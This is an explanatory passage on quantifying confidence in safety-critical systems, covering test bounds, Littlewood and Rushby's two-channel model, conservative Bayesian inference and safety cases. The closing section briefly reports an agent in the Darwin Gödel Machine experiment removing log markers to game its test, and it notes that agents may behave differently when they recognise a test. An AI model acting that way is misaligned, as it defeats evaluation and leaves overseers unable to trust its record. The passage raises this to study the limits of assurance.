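The theorem also lets designers learn about rare events from common ones. Suppose that an obstacle appears at a dangerous distance once a month, but the cart brakes hard a hundred times a day for ordinary reasons, such as a red light at a crossing. Designers can then collect 3,000 measurements of its braking in one month, while collecting 3,000 dangerous encounters would take 250 years.

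Without such a connection, counting a common event can be misleading. Makers of self-driving cars count disengagements, when a human driver takes over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider forecasts of disengagements useful for planning tests, but in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* they argue against basing safety decisions on the trend. The number could fall because the car drives better, or because drivers have come to trust it and no longer step in when they should.

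A measurement also shows how close each trial came to failing. A cart that brakes at 4.3 m/s² and one that brakes at 5 m/s² both miss the foam block, but the first result is a warning. If the readings drop from 5 to 4.6 over a year, a mechanic can replace the brake pads before an accident.

This margin is useful for noticing trouble early, but it does not justify claiming that a violation is extremely unlikely. Suppose the readings average 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the limit of 4.2 is eight standard deviations below the average. If the readings followed a bell curve, the chance of a violation would be less than one in a quadrillion. But we can't learn the shape of the curve that far out from 3,000 dry stops, and readings from a puddle would not follow that curve anyway. If we know only the average and standard deviation, we can guarantee only that the chance is at most 1/(1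 + 8²), or about 1.5%, which is a weaker bound than the 0.1% from simple counting.

A proof with many assumptions can give less assurance than direct tests. If a proof depends on ten separate assumptions, and 3,000 trials of each without a failure limit its failure rate to 0.1%, the limit for all ten combined is 1%. Each limit also carries a 5% risk that the test series was unusually lucky, so the ten together justify only 50% confidence. Restoring 95% requires 99.5% confidence in each limit, which raises the number of trials per assumption from 3/p to 5.3/p, where p is the failure rate limit, or from 3,000 to 5,300 in this example.

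### A channel that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody claimed that so much code was free of faults, so the system was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby asked how reliable anyone can claim the two systems are together.

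Multiplying two systems' failure rates underestimates how often both fail, because some demands are hard for any system. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands, independently of the other, and never on the rest. Each system then fails on one in 1,000 demands. Multiplying those rates gives one joint failure in a million demands, but the actual rate is 1% × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000.

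Littlewood and Rushby get around this by asking a different question about the simple system. They call it perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs, and they ask how likely it is to be imperfect. Let p_A be the probability that the complicated system fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. They assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Whether the backup is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so it reveals nothing about whether this demand is a hard one. Multiplication is therefore allowed after all:

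P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

In practice, assessors know neither number exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If the main system fails in a test, they may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what both systems were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one further probability, C, and assume that in this case both systems are certain to fail:

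P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. To support a similar claim by testing alone, the 3/n rule would require 150,000 demands without a failure, instead of 3,000 for the main system. A proof that the assessors trust only to 99% would make up the difference.

A valid proof does not make the backup perfect in this sense, so P_B also has to include the chance that the backup's specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody had experience estimating such a probability.

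C soon becomes the largest term. If better engineering reduces both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴, their product falls by a factor of a thousand, but the total falls only from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to slightly over 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance advises assessors never to claim less than 10⁻⁵ for causes that affect all channels.

Such a cause affected an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that the system had rated healthier could not send commands to them. A separate device measured the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but a warning computer blocked the alarm unless both pump computers had failed. The same mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy had left the faulty computer in control and disabled the backup. The crew landed safely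 in Amsterdam.

The cart's designers could copy the arrangement, with a neural network that decides when to slow down and a small proved program that brakes if the network does not slow the cart in time. This would protect people against mistakes by the network. It would not help on the wet floor, because both programs use the same brakes and tyres. The 0.1% for poor braking belongs in C, because improving either program cannot reduce it. A backup for that case would have to stop the cart differently, such as by lowering a rubber foot onto the floor.

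Later work does not require the backup to be perfect. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a "quasi-perfect" backup, which may fail, but so rarely that the failures make no practical difference. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how assessors can revise a cautious estimate of the whole system's probability of failure after the system has handled a number of demands without failing.

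### Starting from a cautious belief

The sum for the cart mixed two kinds of number. The 0.1% for the brakes is a limit from a test, while the figures for the proof and the requirement are beliefs. The test's 95% confidence does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. To get that probability, assessors have to start with a prior over the possible failure rates and update it with Bayes' rule.

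Few people can honestly state a complete prior, and when tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details they invent. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor states the failure rate ε that the engineers were aiming for and a prior confidence θ that they achieved it. The method then uses the prior that fits both statements and gives the least favourable conclusion.

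If the tests produce no failures, it is easy to see what the least favourable prior looks like. The share θ sits exactly at ε, the highest failure rate that meets the target. The rest sits just above p, the highest rate that the requirement allows, where the system is unacceptable but the tests have the least chance of exposing it. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the system meets the requirement is at least

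θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the cart's brakes, let the requirement be p = 0.1% and the engineers' target ε = 0.01%. The number of trials that produces a probability of 95% then depends on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence that the brakes meet the target | Trials without a violation |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,710 |
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | about 830 |

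Proofs can enter the calculation through θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating θ from history, as the fraction of similar systems with similar proofs that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. The same formula reduces Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 69 million for someone who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. The method avoids invented detail, but the 90% is still somebody's judgement, and a person who starts at 0% will remain at 0% regardless of the test results.

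The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the cart makes ten hard stops a day for 300 days. The floor is wet on 1% of days, and every stop on those days violates the proof's assumption. The chance of meeting no wet day is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 3,000 stops therefore support a limit of about 1%, not 0.1%, because only the 300 days count as separate trials.

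Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to tests that may be correlated. They found that a long run of successes will eventually lower an assessor's confidence unless it was high enough at the start. Sometimes a run with a few failures even inspires more confidence than a run with none. This might happen with the cart because a flawless record could come from a reliable cart or from tests that all took place in the same dry corner. A few scattered failures would suggest that the tests had reached more varied floors.

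Poor records cause a different problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's next action or intervenes. The monitor can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. A log that counts these mistakes without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

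Better logs are hard to produce. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. To find out, somebody has to reconstruct what the car would have done without the braking, which requires a model of how the other drivers would have reacted. The tests meant to check one model of the environment then depend on another.

### Checking one robot in several ways

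Some researchers compare methods that look at the same behaviour in different ways, rather than combining numbers as the methods so far do. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) applies this to BERT 2, a robot that hands objects to a human co-worker in a factory. The handover is the most critical moment because the robot has to let go at the right time.

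The researchers used three methods on this one task:

- model checking of a simplified description of the task;
- a simulator, in which the robot's real code worked with a simulated person;
- experiments in which people took objects from the real robot.

Model checking, simulation and experiments each make up for something that another lacks. A model checker checks every case, but in a description that relies on someone's assumptions about how the sensors and the person behave. Experiments involve real hands and real sensors, but only a few handovers. The simulator lies in between, since it runs the real code many times but with an artificial person.

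The comparison is most informative when the results disagree. Suppose the model checker finds that the robot never lets go before the person has taken hold, but the real robot drops one object in fifty. The researchers would then know that the description is wrong somewhere, perhaps about the sensor in the robot's hand. They could correct the description, repeat the check, and add the case to the simulator.

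Agreement is harder to interpret. If the same people wrote the description and programmed the simulated person, both may contain the same mistaken idea of how people reach for things. Their agreement then gives little more confidence than either one alone, for the same reason that Littlewood and Rushby needed C. Experiments with real people protect best against this shared mistake, but they are also the most expensive trials, and the 3/n rule applies to them.

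### Putting the evidence into an argument

In safety-critical industries, engineers often present their evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a safety case starts from the losses to avoid and how often people could tolerate them. The engineers then divide each claim into smaller ones until they can support each one with evidence.

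A small safety case for the cart might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The cart brakes at 4.2 m/s² or more on the floors where it works | 3,000 measured stops, and a reading from every later one | A new floor polish; trials on dry days only |
| If so, it stops within 12 m from 10 m/s | A machine-checked proof | A delay that the model leaves out |
| It never goes faster than 10 m/s with an obstacle 12 m ahead | A proved speed limiter; tests of the distance sensor | A glass door that the sensor misses |
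| Stopping without contact prevents harm | A review of past accidents; trials with loaded carts | A crate that slides off |

People who write a safety case can easily neglect the last column, because they usually want the system approved. Salako and Muhammad mention an approach called Assurance 2.0, which requires engineers to state reasons each claim might be false and deal with them openly.

The car industry has separate standards for different parts of the table. According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO 26262 covers components that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though every component works as designed. The wet floor and the sliding crate fall under ISO 21448, so a company could follow ISO 26262 perfectly and still miss both.

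Safety cases have since spread to general-purpose AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do this. The format suits this purpose because it accepts any kind of evidence, but developers may lack the evidence they need. If they claimed that a chatbot never misleads anyone, for example, they would have no theorem connecting an easy measurement to that harm.

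### Tests also have premises

In a 2016 mailing list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's figures, one engineer calculated that driving a hundred cars for a year could show that they crash no more often than human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that this holds only if the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers, so a million miles on dry motorways would not be enough.

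The calculation assumes that nothing important will change between testing and use. Another contributor, in the later discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called this assumption "invariance of everything". He still found such calculations useful, because a claim that fails even in these ideal conditions is certainly exaggerated. A claim that passes is less certain to be right, because conditions can change. If a cleaning company switches to a more slippery polish, for example, the cart's 3,000 stops are evidence only about the old floor surface.

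The premise "the future will resemble the tests" is an environment axiom, and a vaguer one than most, but a proof can make it more precise. Someone who has only counted collisions with a foam block cannot tell which changes matter, and would have to worry about new lamps as much as new floor polish. The theorem about the cart limits the relevant changes to those that affect how hard it brakes, how quickly it reacts or where the obstacle is. After a change of floor polish, the testers know to measure the braking again.

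Some agents can respond to the test itself, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment by removing the log markers. This makes it harder to argue that test conditions resemble real use. If an agent can recognise a test, a long run of successes may show only how it behaves during tests.

The agent may also change after the tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that tests support a claim only about the version of the software tested. If the cart's makers update its program every month, they can never finish 3,000 trials with the foam block on the current version before they replace it. The measurements of the floor and the brakes still apply after an update, as long as the new program uses the brakes in the same way. The makers then have to repeat the proof for the new program, which a computer can do overnight.
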